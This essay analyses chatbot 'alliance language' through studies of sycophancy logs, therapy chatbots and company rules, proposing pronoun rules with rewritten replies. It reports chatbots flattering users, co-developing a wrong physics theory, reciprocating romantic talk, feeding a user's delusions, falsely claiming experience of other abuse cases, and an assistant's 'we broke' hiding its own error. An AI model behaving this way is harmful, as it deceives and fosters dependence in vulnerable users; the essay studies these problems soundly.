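In these logs, chatbots openly praise or encourage users in about two thirds of their messages, so users don't need to infer approval from a pronoun. In one exchange, the chatbot offered to explore the user's idea further because it was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The offer to explore it together is alliance language, but the approval comes from the reason given for the offer. The logs are therefore evidence about sycophancy, but provide little evidence about whether "we" alone creates perceived endorsement.

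In another case, the chatbot proposed a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", and the user developed it further with the chatbot. "Our theory" would have been a fair description because they both worked on it, and calling it "your theory" instead would not have made the physics any less wrong.

### Who says it first, and what follows

The order of messages gives some idea of whether the user or the chatbot leads. One user brought up partnership first, thanking the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", and the chatbot took it further, answering, "I'm proud to have walked this with you." Romantic talk followed the same order across the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages.

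After users treated the chatbot as a person, it was more likely to claim feelings or express romantic interest, but it referred to a partnership about as often as usual. The labels are so unreliable, though, that they could easily have hidden a real increase.

Moore and colleagues also found that messages expressing romantic interest or a platonic bond tended to come before longer stretches of conversation. Romantic messages were followed by more than twice as many further messages. Talk of a bond may keep people chatting, but the same result could appear if it had no effect.

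Talk of a bond could predict a long remaining conversation simply because only long conversations get far enough to include it. Suppose chatbots never mentioned a bond before message 50. The median conversation in the logs, at 14 messages, would end before any such talk, while a conversation of 200 messages would contain plenty. The researchers adjusted for how far through its conversation each message came, but this would not fix the problem, because halfway through, the short conversation has 7 messages left and the long one has 100. The researchers say that such talk might cause heavy use or result from it.

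### Why these cases can't show that wording caused harm

The 19 logs also have no comparison group. All the participants had reported harm, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. In 18 of the 19, the model labelled at least five of the chatbot's messages as references to a partnership or connection. Even if every label were right, nobody knows what the figure would be for equally long conversations that ended well. If it were also about 95%, the wording wouldn't distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. A figure of 10% would make the wording a useful warning sign but wouldn't prove that it caused harm, because lonely people might both invite that kind of talk and be more at risk.

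Court complaints are more selective still. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Moore and colleagues say the lawsuits include allegations of dependency, addiction and delusions, and the law centre's announcement accuses ChatGPT of "emotional manipulation". These allegations are not findings. Lawyers write complaints to win cases, so they have a strong reason to quote the most intimate lines from a log that may run to thousands of messages. If the log is genuine, a quotation can show that a chatbot wrote something, but not how often it wrote such things or whether the person would have been safe without them.

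Companies could get much better evidence from A/B tests like the one OpenAI ran before the April update. For a few months, one group of users would get a model that offers help without claiming a partnership, and another would get the usual model. Serious harm is rare, so the groups would have to be large. If it affected 1 in 10,000 users of the plainer model and the usual wording raised the rate to 1.5 in 10,000, the test would need about 780,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than a university laboratory could recruit, but the two groups together would be only about 0.3% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025.

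## Chatbot users who report an alliance

Unlike the people in those logs, who said that a chatbot had harmed them, many users say that one has helped them. Some rate their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a therapist. Researchers get these ratings by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name in the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists wrote for human therapists. The ratings measure how much of an alliance people feel, but not whether words like "let's" contributed to it.

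### Questions written for a human therapist

Woebot was a scripted chatbot that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) analysed ratings from 36,070 people who had used Woebot for no more than five days. All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker. Users rated 12 statements from 1 to 5, and the table shows seven of them, some shortened.

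| Statement | Part of the alliance | Average rating | What it credits Woebot with |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am clearer about how I might change | Task | 2.53 | Nothing |
| I have new ways of looking at my problem | Task | 2.93 | Nothing |
| Woebot and I collaborate on setting goals | Goal | 2.88 | A part in choosing goals |
| Woebot and I agree on what I should work on | Goal | 3.45 | A view of what matters |
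| Woebot likes me | Bond | 3.89 | Liking |
| Woebot and I respect each other | Bond | 4.20 | Respect |
| Woebot cares about me even when it disapproves of what I do | Bond | 3.54 | Care and disapproval |

The statements about tasks apply easily to software, since people can get a new way of looking at a problem from a chatbot or a book. Those about goals apply only to a partner that can at least keep track of a goal. The four statements about the bond make the least literal sense for software, because they all attribute an attitude towards the user to Woebot, yet users gave them the highest ratings on average.

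It isn't clear what these users meant. Some may have believed that Woebot liked them, while others may have answered the way people say a video game character hates them. Someone who thinks software can't like anybody has no good answer, because the lowest rating in the usual version is "seldom". The questions also appeared in the chat with Woebot, which may have made people reluctant to say it didn't care.

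The last statement is relevant to perceived endorsement because a user who fully agrees with it must think that Woebot sometimes disapproves of what they do. Such a user feels a bond with Woebot but doesn't take that bond as approval.

Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the problem in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*. Their scripted chatbot, Lumy, coached cancer patients through relaxation exercises in an app called CanRelax. They named Lumy in the statements about the bond but the app in those about goals and tasks, so nobody had to say what Lumy's goals were. But a gap between the bond and task scores may then partly reflect a preference for a character over an app.

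### High scores for the bond, lower ones for goals and tasks

Woebot users' average bond score was 3.84. Darcy and colleagues compared this with published scores of 4.0 for individual CBT with a human therapist and 3.8 for group CBT, which is why their title refers to "human-level bonds". They compared only the bond, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, give scores for all three parts of the alliance from 793 text sessions between professional counsellors and clients on a Chinese platform.

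| Who or what people rated | Bond | Goal | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counsellors (Li and colleagues) | 4.07 | 3.89 | 3.65 |
| Woebot (Darcy and colleagues) | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 |
| Lumy and its app (Schläpfer and colleagues) | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 |

Woebot scored 0.23 points below the counsellors on the bond but more than 0.6 below on goals and tasks. The groups differ in country, language and the problems they brought, so the exact gaps mean little. Woebot's users had used it for less than a week, which may partly explain its lower scores, but Lumy's task score was lower still after four weeks of use. On these figures, "human-level" describes the bond much better than it describes goals and tasks.

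Only about a fifth of the 177,212 eligible Woebot users answered, and people who had already stopped using it probably did not. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) found a similar bond score of 3.98 among 1,205 Wysa users, also within five days.

Still, people don't seem to give high alliance scores to everything that offers help. The review *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* describes a study in which alliance scores were 0.83 standard deviations higher for a chatbot than for self-help reading.

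### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that uses generative AI to write its replies. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested it on 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and then four weeks of access without prompts, and the other 104 to a waiting list.

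Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that their concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages measure change from the users' own starting points. Some people on a waiting list also get better, so Therabot's own effect was probably smaller, but its users improved significantly more than the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

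Their average alliance score was 3.59 out of 5. Heinz and colleagues call this comparable to ordinary outpatient therapy, while the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* calls it moderate. The standard deviation was 1.27, which is large for a five-point scale, so some users must have felt a close alliance and others very little.

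Therabot, a chatbot with good trial results, used alliance language. Dartmouth gives an example of what it might write to someone who feels nervous and overwhelmed: "Let's take a step back and ask why you feel that way." The trial can't show that this language helped, because the comparison group was on a waiting list and had no chatbot. Therabot's users might have gained as much from the same therapy techniques in impersonal wording, or just from writing about their feelings for six hours. In The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, calls the waiting list "reasonable enough" because most people with these conditions aren't in treatment, but he hopes for a direct comparison with human therapists.

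The researchers also reviewed Therabot's conversations, and staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. At the same rate, a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions, though a general-purpose app would have fewer users with a diagnosis, so its rate would probably be lower. Michael Heinz, the first author, says no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

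### Studies from 2026

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, a harder test than comparing it with a waiting list. They randomly assigned people who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment to one of the two chatbots or to neither, and analysed results for 147 of them. Compared with no chatbot, the therapy chatbot reduced depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations after three weeks, and ChatGPT reduced them by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing. The trial was too small to show that the two work equally well, and it didn't measure alliance.

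Other results are less encouraging. In *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, Shroff (2026) reports that a chatbot did not help people with anxiety or depression during pregnancy or after birth.

Alliance scores often rise among people who keep using a chatbot, but most people stop. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) followed 348 active users of Clare, a chatbot based on a language model. After four weeks, 53 still met the study's criteria. Their alliance scores had risen by 0.20 points out of 5, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42. If the other 295 had come to like Clare less, the average for all 348 could have fallen.

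An earlier report on Clare's users, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, found that the alliance formed within three to five days and was stronger in people who were lonely or had more symptoms. A smaller diary study, *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, doesn't show this pattern, since 7 of its 12 participants with low wellbeing described at least a light bond with a chatbot, compared with 11 of the 14 others.

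A strong alliance may also be a sign of heavy use. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. People who used it more, by any of four measures, reported a stronger alliance after four weeks. Better functioning in daily life was linked mainly to consistent use. A company that got people to chat for longer might therefore see its alliance scores rise without its users coping much better.

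Schläpfer and colleagues found that, among 117 of their cancer patients, those with a stronger alliance at week 4 had slightly less distress at week 10, after adjustment for their distress at the start. The correlations were −0.20 for tasks, −0.19 for goals and −0.10 for the bond, and all but the last were statistically significant. These results don't prove that the bond matters less, because the three correlations are close and so many patients gave the bond nearly full marks that its scores varied too little to predict much.

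None of these studies isolates the effect of pronouns, though a trial like Therabot's could easily do so by giving half of its users "Try taking a step back" instead of "Let's take a step back".

### Accounts on Reddit

People also use chatbots for support outside research studies, and many describe it online. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) collected 5,126 such posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit. Language models labelled each post's sentiment towards the AI and, where the post mentioned them, the three parts of the alliance. The researchers excluded neutral posts and used *Cramér's V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), to measure how strongly each part was associated with sentiment.

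| Part of the alliance | Posts compared | Association with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,414 | 0.93 |
| Goals | 1,954 | 0.79 |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 |

The figures agree with the test statistics published beside them, but the contrast partly results from how the labels were defined. A post counted as aligned on tasks if the AI was helping with something like coping or journaling, and people who say that a chatbot helps them will nearly always sound positive about it. The bond label overlaps less with sentiment, because someone can feel close to a chatbot and wish they didn't. In one post that the models labelled as showing a strong bond, a person who used Character.AI during psychotic episodes said that the bot fed their delusions and that they didn't know how to stop.

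Aghakhani and Rezapour say that posts combining a strong bond with negative sentiment often reported overattachment, including addiction and emotional dependence. They don't say how many posts did so, but the number with this combination must be smaller than about 405, because the models detected a strong bond in only 7.9% of all posts.

The counts of posts comparing AI with human therapy are also inconsistent. In the text, 639 posts called AI worse, 478 called it complementary and 163 called it better, but the percentages in the appendix allow for only about 175 that called it worse. In both versions, few people thought AI was better.

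### Regular users and the Fang trial

The 24 people in *Generative Confidants* used AI for emotional support at least weekly, and 22 of them described it as having a mixture of human and machine qualities. One said that it has no face, body or real emotions, while also calling it "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend". Twenty-one stressed that they controlled the conversation.

Eight participants received messages in which the AI claimed presence or feelings, such as "You are not alone in this" and "I'm so damn proud of you". The AI repeatedly reminded twelve participants that it would always be available. The researchers think such language may discourage people from remembering that they are talking to a machine. Half of the participants worried about sycophancy, addiction or isolation.

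*Generative Confidants* also summarises a study by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which people who talked to ChatGPT more than the experiment required reported socialising less, being more emotionally dependent on it and using it in more problematic ways. Although the study was randomised, this finding doesn't show that chatting caused the dependence, because participants chose how much extra to talk. Randomisation supports causal conclusions only when comparing groups that the experimenters created. Someone who was already seeing less of their friends would have had more time and more reason to talk to ChatGPT.

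In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, alliance was somewhat stronger among people who used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.26). Some of the users with the highest alliance scores may therefore also be among the most dependent. Most respondents found the chatbots helpful, though, and only 11% reported bad experiences.

### Whether the wording deceives users

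Critics call this kind of language *deceptive empathy*. A program loses nothing if the user gets worse, so it is false to suggest that the two share a stake in the outcome. The suggestion may also lead people to mistake a product for treatment.

The charge fits "I'm so damn proud of you," which claims a feeling, much better than "Let's take a step back," which claims none and which Therabot can act on by asking the next question. But the most worrying reply in *Generative Confidants* contains no alliance language. A participant had broken off contact with an abusive relative who knew their address, and was afraid of being found. The AI replied that it had "seen many other people" in this situation and that none of them had been found or harassed. It had no such experience, and a person who believed it might not take precautions such as changing the locks.

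Wording deceives people only if it also produces a false belief, and the critics have less evidence of that. Woebot presented itself openly as a robot and told users about its limits. In its first trial, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), participants called it "a friend" and a "fun little dude". These descriptions are affectionate, but they don't suggest that the participants thought they were talking to a person. It would help settle the matter if researchers asked users who say that Woebot likes them whether it is able to like anyone. If most say no, a high bond score isn't a sign that they have been fooled.

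There is little sign that users generally mistake chatbots for therapy either. Far more of the Reddit posts described AI as a complement to therapy than as better than therapy, and 11 of the 24 regular users wanted it tied more closely to human support. Users seem more likely to assume that someone is monitoring their conversations. Therabot's users had staff who could step in, and a person who reads the same friendly "let's" in an ordinary app might expect the same oversight. An alliance score wouldn't reveal this assumption, because none of the 12 statements covers who is responsible if things go wrong. If ChatGPT can lower depression scores about as much as a therapy chatbot, as the trial by Kuta and colleagues suggests, users also have some reason to regard it as treatment, even though it lacks a clinic's safeguards.

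### Whether a felt alliance helps

Defenders reply that a felt alliance can help people who know they are talking to software. There is good evidence that people can feel an alliance despite knowing this. Lumy's users had been told that it was a chatbot, and Clare's had been told the same in an introductory call, yet both groups rated the alliance highly.

It is much less certain that feeling an alliance helps users. In the cancer study, the link with recovery was weak, and clearest for goals and tasks, which don't require a chatbot to claim any feelings. Schläpfer and colleagues note that recent studies of generative AI chatbots have measured alliance without testing whether it predicts outcomes. Therabot's users felt an alliance and also got better, but that doesn't show that the alliance caused the improvement.

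Defenders have a good answer to the complaint that the bond is one-sided. In the counselling sessions that Li and colleagues studied, counsellors' ratings of the bond correlated at only 0.22 with their clients' ratings. So clients of human counsellors also often feel a closeness that the counsellor doesn't report, and Li and colleagues cite research in which clients' views predicted success better than counsellors' views did. A critic could reply that a counsellor who feels no warmth still has professional duties and can lose their job for neglecting them.

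Chatbots' lack of a stake in users' lives may even be part of their appeal. In *Generative Confidants*, 17 of the 24 participants valued being safe from judgement or gossip, and one explained that an AI "can't form opinions about you". Jacobson suspects that Therabot's users felt comfortable for much the same reason. If so, claims of feeling could backfire, because a chatbot that can be proud of a user can presumably also be disappointed. After a month without drinking, someone who reads "I'm so damn proud of you" might be slower to admit a relapse than someone who reads "A month is a long time to keep that up".

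## Rules for using this language

Developers can give an assistant rules about replies like "I'm so damn proud of you" or "our plan is solid". Some companies publish their rules, which already cover flattery, claims of feeling and emotional dependence. OpenAI's rules address "we" only through examples, so a developer who wanted a rule for the pronoun itself would have to write one and find a way to check that the assistant follows it.

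### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can change it.

| Rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't weaken the user's wish for human relationships or escalate emotional closeness | Root | No user or developer |
| Don't flatter the user or change an answer just to agree | User | A user or developer, by asking explicitly |
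| Sound like a colleague, not a close friend | Guideline | A user or developer, even without asking, for instance by writing casually |
| Be warm without becoming saccharine | Guideline | The same |

A colleague is a good comparison for alliance language, because colleagues often say "let's" about work but don't usually tell each other "you mean the world to me".

OpenAI illustrates the rules with invented requests and sample replies, which it approves or rejects. When a user wants help with algebra, it approves "Let's work through it together." When a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, it rejects "What we've built here is unique and powerful". It also rejects a reply to someone considering suicide that begins "I don't feel comfortable talking about this, let's instead talk about". This "let's" includes the user just as the algebra one does, but the assistant uses it to get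 out of the conversation. OpenAI evidently judges replies by what the assistant proposes or claims, regardless of the pronoun it uses.

A list of forbidden phrases couldn't reproduce OpenAI's judgments about this language. OpenAI approves "I'm always here to help in any way I can" as an answer to a user who calls the assistant their favourite AI, but rejects "I'm always here for you" as part of a gushing answer to a lonely user.

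The examples are less consistent about feelings. The assistant shouldn't pretend to have any, yet it may say that it is "rooting for you", and it looks forward to "many more conversations together" in the approved answer to the compliment. A user could easily take either as a claim of feeling. The assistant claims less when it says "Let's work through it together", because it can do its share of the algebra.

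OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why some rules are easier to change than others. Tone can follow the context, but truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes", so only an explicit instruction can change them. It is unclear which kind of rule should cover the phrase "our plan". If the phrase is only a matter of tone, the assistant can use it with a chatty user without being asked. If it makes users think the assistant approves of the plan, it belongs under the rule against sycophancy, and a user's chatty style shouldn't be enough reason to use it.

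### Anthropic's constitution and DeepMind's Sparrow

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining the company's reasons. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or to encourage them to rely on it when doing so isn't in their interest, but it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Claude can give emotional support but should also care whether the person has other sources of support. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values, though Claude may not always live up to them.

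A sensible test for alliance language is whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Users would probably not mind "let's" if it made a dull tax form more bearable, but they would mind very much if "our plan" sounded like approval and helped persuade them to invest their savings. The test is hard to apply because the assistant has to choose its words before it knows how the user will take them.

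DeepMind set stricter rules in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot. DeVrio and colleagues summarise four of them as no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, and not human. The rule against relationships seems to exclude "we'll get through this together", while "let's check the figures" is a borderline case.

The rule against opinions could do harm here because it would stop the assistant from telling the café owner "I think the risk is too high", which is the clearest way to prevent perceived endorsement. A developer who wants the assistant to seem less human should be careful not to remove its ability to disagree.

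Telling users that the assistant isn't human may not make it seem less human. DeVrio and colleagues point out that a line like "I'm just a language model!" can suggest that the assistant is able to assess itself, which people associate with humans.

### Style guides and laws

Companies were writing guidance on "we" in software long before chatbots became popular. Apple's interface guidelines advise designers to avoid the word because readers may not know who it refers to. For example, an error message should say that the content couldn't load, not that "we" are having trouble loading it. Microsoft's style guide discourages using "we" for the company because it can suggest an intimidating corporation, but allows "we recommend". The US government's plain-language guidelines, by contrast, encourage agencies to call themselves "we" and the reader "you".

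This advice is less contradictory than it looks, because a letter from a tax office has a clear sender, while an error message may come from the app, the phone or the network. But all three guides are mainly about an organisation's exclusive "we", so they help with "we have updated our delivery terms" and hardly at all with "let's plan the week".

Laws on companion chatbots don't reach this level of detail. California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it isn't one. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot isn't human, and suggest they take a break, at least every three hours. The law exempts bots used only for customer service.

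A companion app could comply with these disclosure rules and still write "we'll get through this together" in every reply, and people can feel an alliance with something they know is software. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 address dependence more directly. They would forbid providers from designing a service with the goal of replacing social contact or creating dependence. But these rules cover the purpose of a service and don't ban particular words either.

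### Whether assistants follow their rules

A published rule is useful only if the assistant usually follows it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each rule, kept 20 prompts per rule, and asked AI judges whether the replies complied. For the main measure, a company's own model judges replies from that company's models against the company's rules.

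| Company | Number of rules | Replies judged compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 76% |
| Google | 23 | 64% |

The researchers picked prompts that would draw out both good and bad replies, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ChatGPT's ordinary replies broke OpenAI's rules. Google's score is also hard to interpret because Gemini was tested against rules that DeepMind wrote for a different chatbot, Sparrow, and may never have been trained to follow them. A model might overlook its own faults when judging itself, but averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results.

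The judges sometimes took a rule too literally. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger told the assistant to give a disclaimer and generic safety advice, so the judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR might have saved someone's life. A judge applying a rule that "we" must be literally true could likewise fail "let's rerun the tests" because only the assistant will run them, even if no user would be misled. Anyone writing such a rule should include examples of harmless cases.

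Twenty prompts are also too few to estimate compliance with any one rule precisely. If 16 of 20 replies comply, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

The models in this audit date from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI released its own compliance tests in March 2026 and reports broad improvement over time, though part of the apparent gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. OpenAI's rules are usually up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so some failures are to be expected.

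### Banning "we"

The simplest rule would bar the assistant from writing "we", "us", "our" or "let's" in its own voice. Nobody would have to decide whom a particular "we" refers to, and a company could check compliance with a word search. The search would have to skip text that the assistant writes for someone else, since a manager's letter to customers may well need "we are sorry for the delay".

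The evidence for banning inclusive "we" is weak. No experiment has shown that it makes people follow wrong advice, and in Oleksa's thesis people moved slightly less towards the advice of the chatbot that used it. The best reason for caution is that models made more mistakes after Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained them to be warmer. "We" was one feature of the warm style, but it may have contributed little or nothing to the mistakes.

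A ban might not reduce accuracy much, since the models that the same researchers trained to be colder were at worst slightly less accurate.

A ban works badly for tutoring. A tutor that can't write "let's check the units" may write "check the units" instead, and in early experiments learners given polite feedback learned more than those given direct feedback. A ban also doesn't cover other alliance language. The assistant could still call the user "mate", write "I'm on your side", or endorse the café with "It's a winner."

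Training a model to avoid "we" could even produce more of these other phrases. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, explains that a model's behaviour depends on deliberate design decisions and on how they generalise, sometimes in unintended ways. A company that bans "we" should therefore check whether the pronoun has gone and whether the replies have become curt, or friendlier in some other way.

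### Allowing "we" only where it is clear and true

A more selective rule would let the assistant write "we" only if the reader can tell whom it includes and the sentence is true of all of them. This treats a misleading "we" as a problem of honesty. A clinic's assistant could write "We recommend waiting" if the clinic's doctors do recommend it, but not if the program alone produced the advice. It also couldn't write "we all forget sometimes" about taking tablets, because that would include the assistant among the people who forget them.

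The best reason for this rule is that readers can't always tell whom "we" includes. For example, a customer who reads "we can fix this" may not know whether they need to do anything. Under the rule, the assistant would write either "you can fix this in your settings" or "the bank will fix this".

The rule does not prevent bad advice, however. It would allow a chatbot to say "our theory" about the "Stillness Wave Theory" in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, because the user and the chatbot did develop it together.

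Checking this rule requires reading each sentence, so a word search isn't enough. An AI judge could help, though probably with many false alarms. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the main AI judge agreed with human annotators 87.5% of the time on a simpler question about "we". If a judge were equally accurate here, for good and bad uses alike, and 50 of every 1,000 replies containing "we" broke the rule, it would correctly flag about 44 replies and wrongly flag about 119.

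| Per 1,000 replies with "we" | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 that break the rule | 44 | 6 |
| 950 that follow it | 119 | 831 |

Only 44 of the 163 flagged replies, or 27%, would break the rule. The flags would be a poor basis for an automatic penalty in training, since most penalties would fall on acceptable replies. But they would be useful to human reviewers, who could read 163 replies instead of 1,000 and miss only six violations.

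### Allowing "we" for shared tasks only

Another option is to allow "we" for work the assistant and user do together, but not for beliefs, decisions or feelings. "Let's compare three rents" would be acceptable, while "we believe in this café", "we've decided to open in May" and "we're so excited" would not. Human partnerships work much like this. An accountant can prepare a budget with a client without wanting the client to open the business, and in Bordin's account of the therapeutic alliance, a therapist can agree on tasks with a patient while questioning the patient's beliefs.

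The evidence for this rule is indirect. Among cancer patients who used the chatbot Lumy, agreement on tasks and goals predicted later distress at least as well as the bond did. An assistant that limits itself to shared work may lose little of what helps people, though the differences were small and the study didn't examine wording. OpenAI's examples also fit the rule, since they approve joint work on algebra and reject "What we've built here".

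The rule is harder to apply when the wording of a task takes something undecided for granted. The rule permits "Let's draw up the opening budget" because it describes joint work, but the phrase assumes that the café will open. "Let's get your deposit back" likewise assumes that the landlord owes the money. The assistant can avoid this by wording the task so that it leaves the question open, as in "let's see what opening would cost" or "let's check whether your landlord can keep the deposit".

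Reviewers could check compliance by looking at the verb that goes with each "we". "Check", "compare" and "draft" normally describe tasks, while "think", "want" and "hope" don't. "Our" has no verb, so reviewers would need a separate list of nouns, such as "plan" and "decision". These checks wouldn't show whether users perceive less endorsement. To test that, a company would have to show people replies written with and without the rule and ask them what the assistant thinks of the plan.

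### Leaving it to the user

The main argument for letting users choose how an assistant talks is that their preferences differ. Learners who preferred indirect feedback gained more from polite tutors, and some participants in the study by Basoah and colleagues enjoyed the slang that others found mocking. Respect for users' autonomy is another reason, since an adult who wants a study partner that says "we" throughout a session should arguably be able to have one.

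But what people like isn't always good for them. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let people try three chatbots, most preferred to keep talking to the one that agreed with them. Thumbs-up ratings contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. The worst case for this rule is probably someone with a delusion who sincerely wants the chatbot to talk like a research partner, because following that preference could make the delusion worse.

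How the assistant learns the preference also matters. A user who types "our plan" and then gets it back in every reply may not have noticed making a choice, unlike one who ticks a box marked "talk to me like a teammate." OpenAI lets a user's style change the assistant's tone without an explicit request, which is sensible for slang but riskier for words that might imply approval.

Some limits would have to apply to everyone, and children would need more. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and the company treats these safeguards as hard rules that users can't override.

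A company could check this rule by changing the preference and seeing whether anything besides the wording changes. It could submit the same risky business plans with the setting on "teammate" and on "impersonal", then count how many replies object to the plan. If the assistant objects to 70% of plans on "teammate" and 80% on "impersonal", testing about 300 plans per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Users who chose the friendlier tone would then also be getting less criticism, which they didn't ask for.

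### Four replies rewritten

The rules give different results when applied to real wording. The table leaves out the rule based on the user's preference because any of these sentences could pass under it.

| Original wording | Ban | Clear and true | Shared tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our plan is solid. Let's draw up the opening budget." | Both sentences fail | "Our" is doubtful, "let's" passes | "Our" fails, "let's" passes |
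| "We broke the login page." | Fails | Fails if only the assistant broke it | Passes |
| "In English, we say 'take a pill'." | Fails | Doubtful | Fails |
| "We'll get through this together." | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The reply to the café owner needs more than a new pronoun, because "your plan is solid" would be just as misleading if the plan is bad. A better version might read:

> I think putting all your savings into this is too risky. If the café closed within a year, you'd have nothing to fall back on. Let's work out what opening would cost and how much you could keep in reserve.

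The "let's" here introduces work that the assistant can do, and it comes after a clear statement of disagreement. It also no longer implies that the café will open.

In a coding session, "we" is often accurate. An assistant may edit files and run tests while the user decides what to build, so "let's add a test" describes a real division of labour. The trouble starts when something breaks. "We broke the login page" sounds gracious, but it hides the assistant's part in the error, and a user may then waste an hour searching their own code. A clearer reply would be:

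> I broke the login page by renaming a variable it depends on. I've changed the name back, and the page loads again. Let's add a test for this before we rename anything else.

OpenAI tells its models to try to acknowledge a significant error immediately and then correct course. If the user's instructions contributed, the assistant should mention that too, as in "You asked me to skip the tests, and I didn't warn you what they covered." The rule about shared tasks fails here because the page was broken during joint work, so the rule should also require the assistant to name whoever made a mistake.

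DeVrio and colleagues note that apologies and admissions of fault can make software seem like a moral agent that others can hold responsible. In a coding session, that side effect seems acceptable because the user needs to know which change caused the error.

The grammar correction is the easiest to rewrite:

> The usual phrase in English is "take a pill".

The rewrite gives the learner the same information without suggesting that the assistant belongs to a group of speakers and the learner doesn't. It is two words longer than the original and barely colder.

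The distressed user is the hardest case. Imagine someone who writes late at night that they can't cope with their divorce. "We'll get through this together" may comfort them, but the assistant isn't going through a divorce, and it won't be there at the court hearing. It could write instead:

> I'm sorry. Dealing with this on your own sounds exhausting. Is there someone you trust who you could call tonight? If it would help, we could work out what to say to them.

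This reply still offers company, but for a task that the assistant can carry out and that leads the user towards another person. It also fits OpenAI's advice to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid unrealistic reassurance and not pretend to know what the user is going through. If the user mentioned suicide, the reply would also need to give a crisis line.

### Whether replies without "we" sound cold

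The obvious objection to these rewrites is that people in distress don't want precision. A reply that avoids every false implication can sound as though a lawyer wrote it, and someone who feels rebuffed may close the chat and tell nobody. OpenAI shares this worry. One of the replies it rejects for a suicidal user is accurate but cold, beginning "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one".

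But it isn't clear that "we" supplies much of the warmth. In Oleksa's thesis, the warm chatbot got people to write much more, but the one that said "we" didn't. The Finnish therapists could share a client's fear without using a pronoun.

Developers can probably restrict "we" without making the assistant cold, as long as they keep its sympathy. Of the rules considered here, a ban is the most likely to make it cold, because a model might learn from the ban that friendliness in general is unwelcome. The rule about shared tasks is less risky because it leaves the assistant a friendly way to offer help.

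### Stating disagreement openly

A more serious objection is that the pronoun matters far less than what the assistant says about the plan. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this, since the verdict in a reply changed people's judgments and a friendlier tone had no clear effect. A company with limited time should therefore make sure its assistant objects to bad plans before worrying about "our".

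The two concerns also interact. If the assistant has written "I think this is too risky", a later "our budget" probably won't lead many users to think it approves. If it has expressed no view, users can judge its opinion only from the wording. A researcher could test this with four versions of a reply, using "our" or "your", with or without the warning. If the pronoun affects perceived endorsement only when the warning is missing, companies need to restrict "our" only in replies that don't give a verdict.

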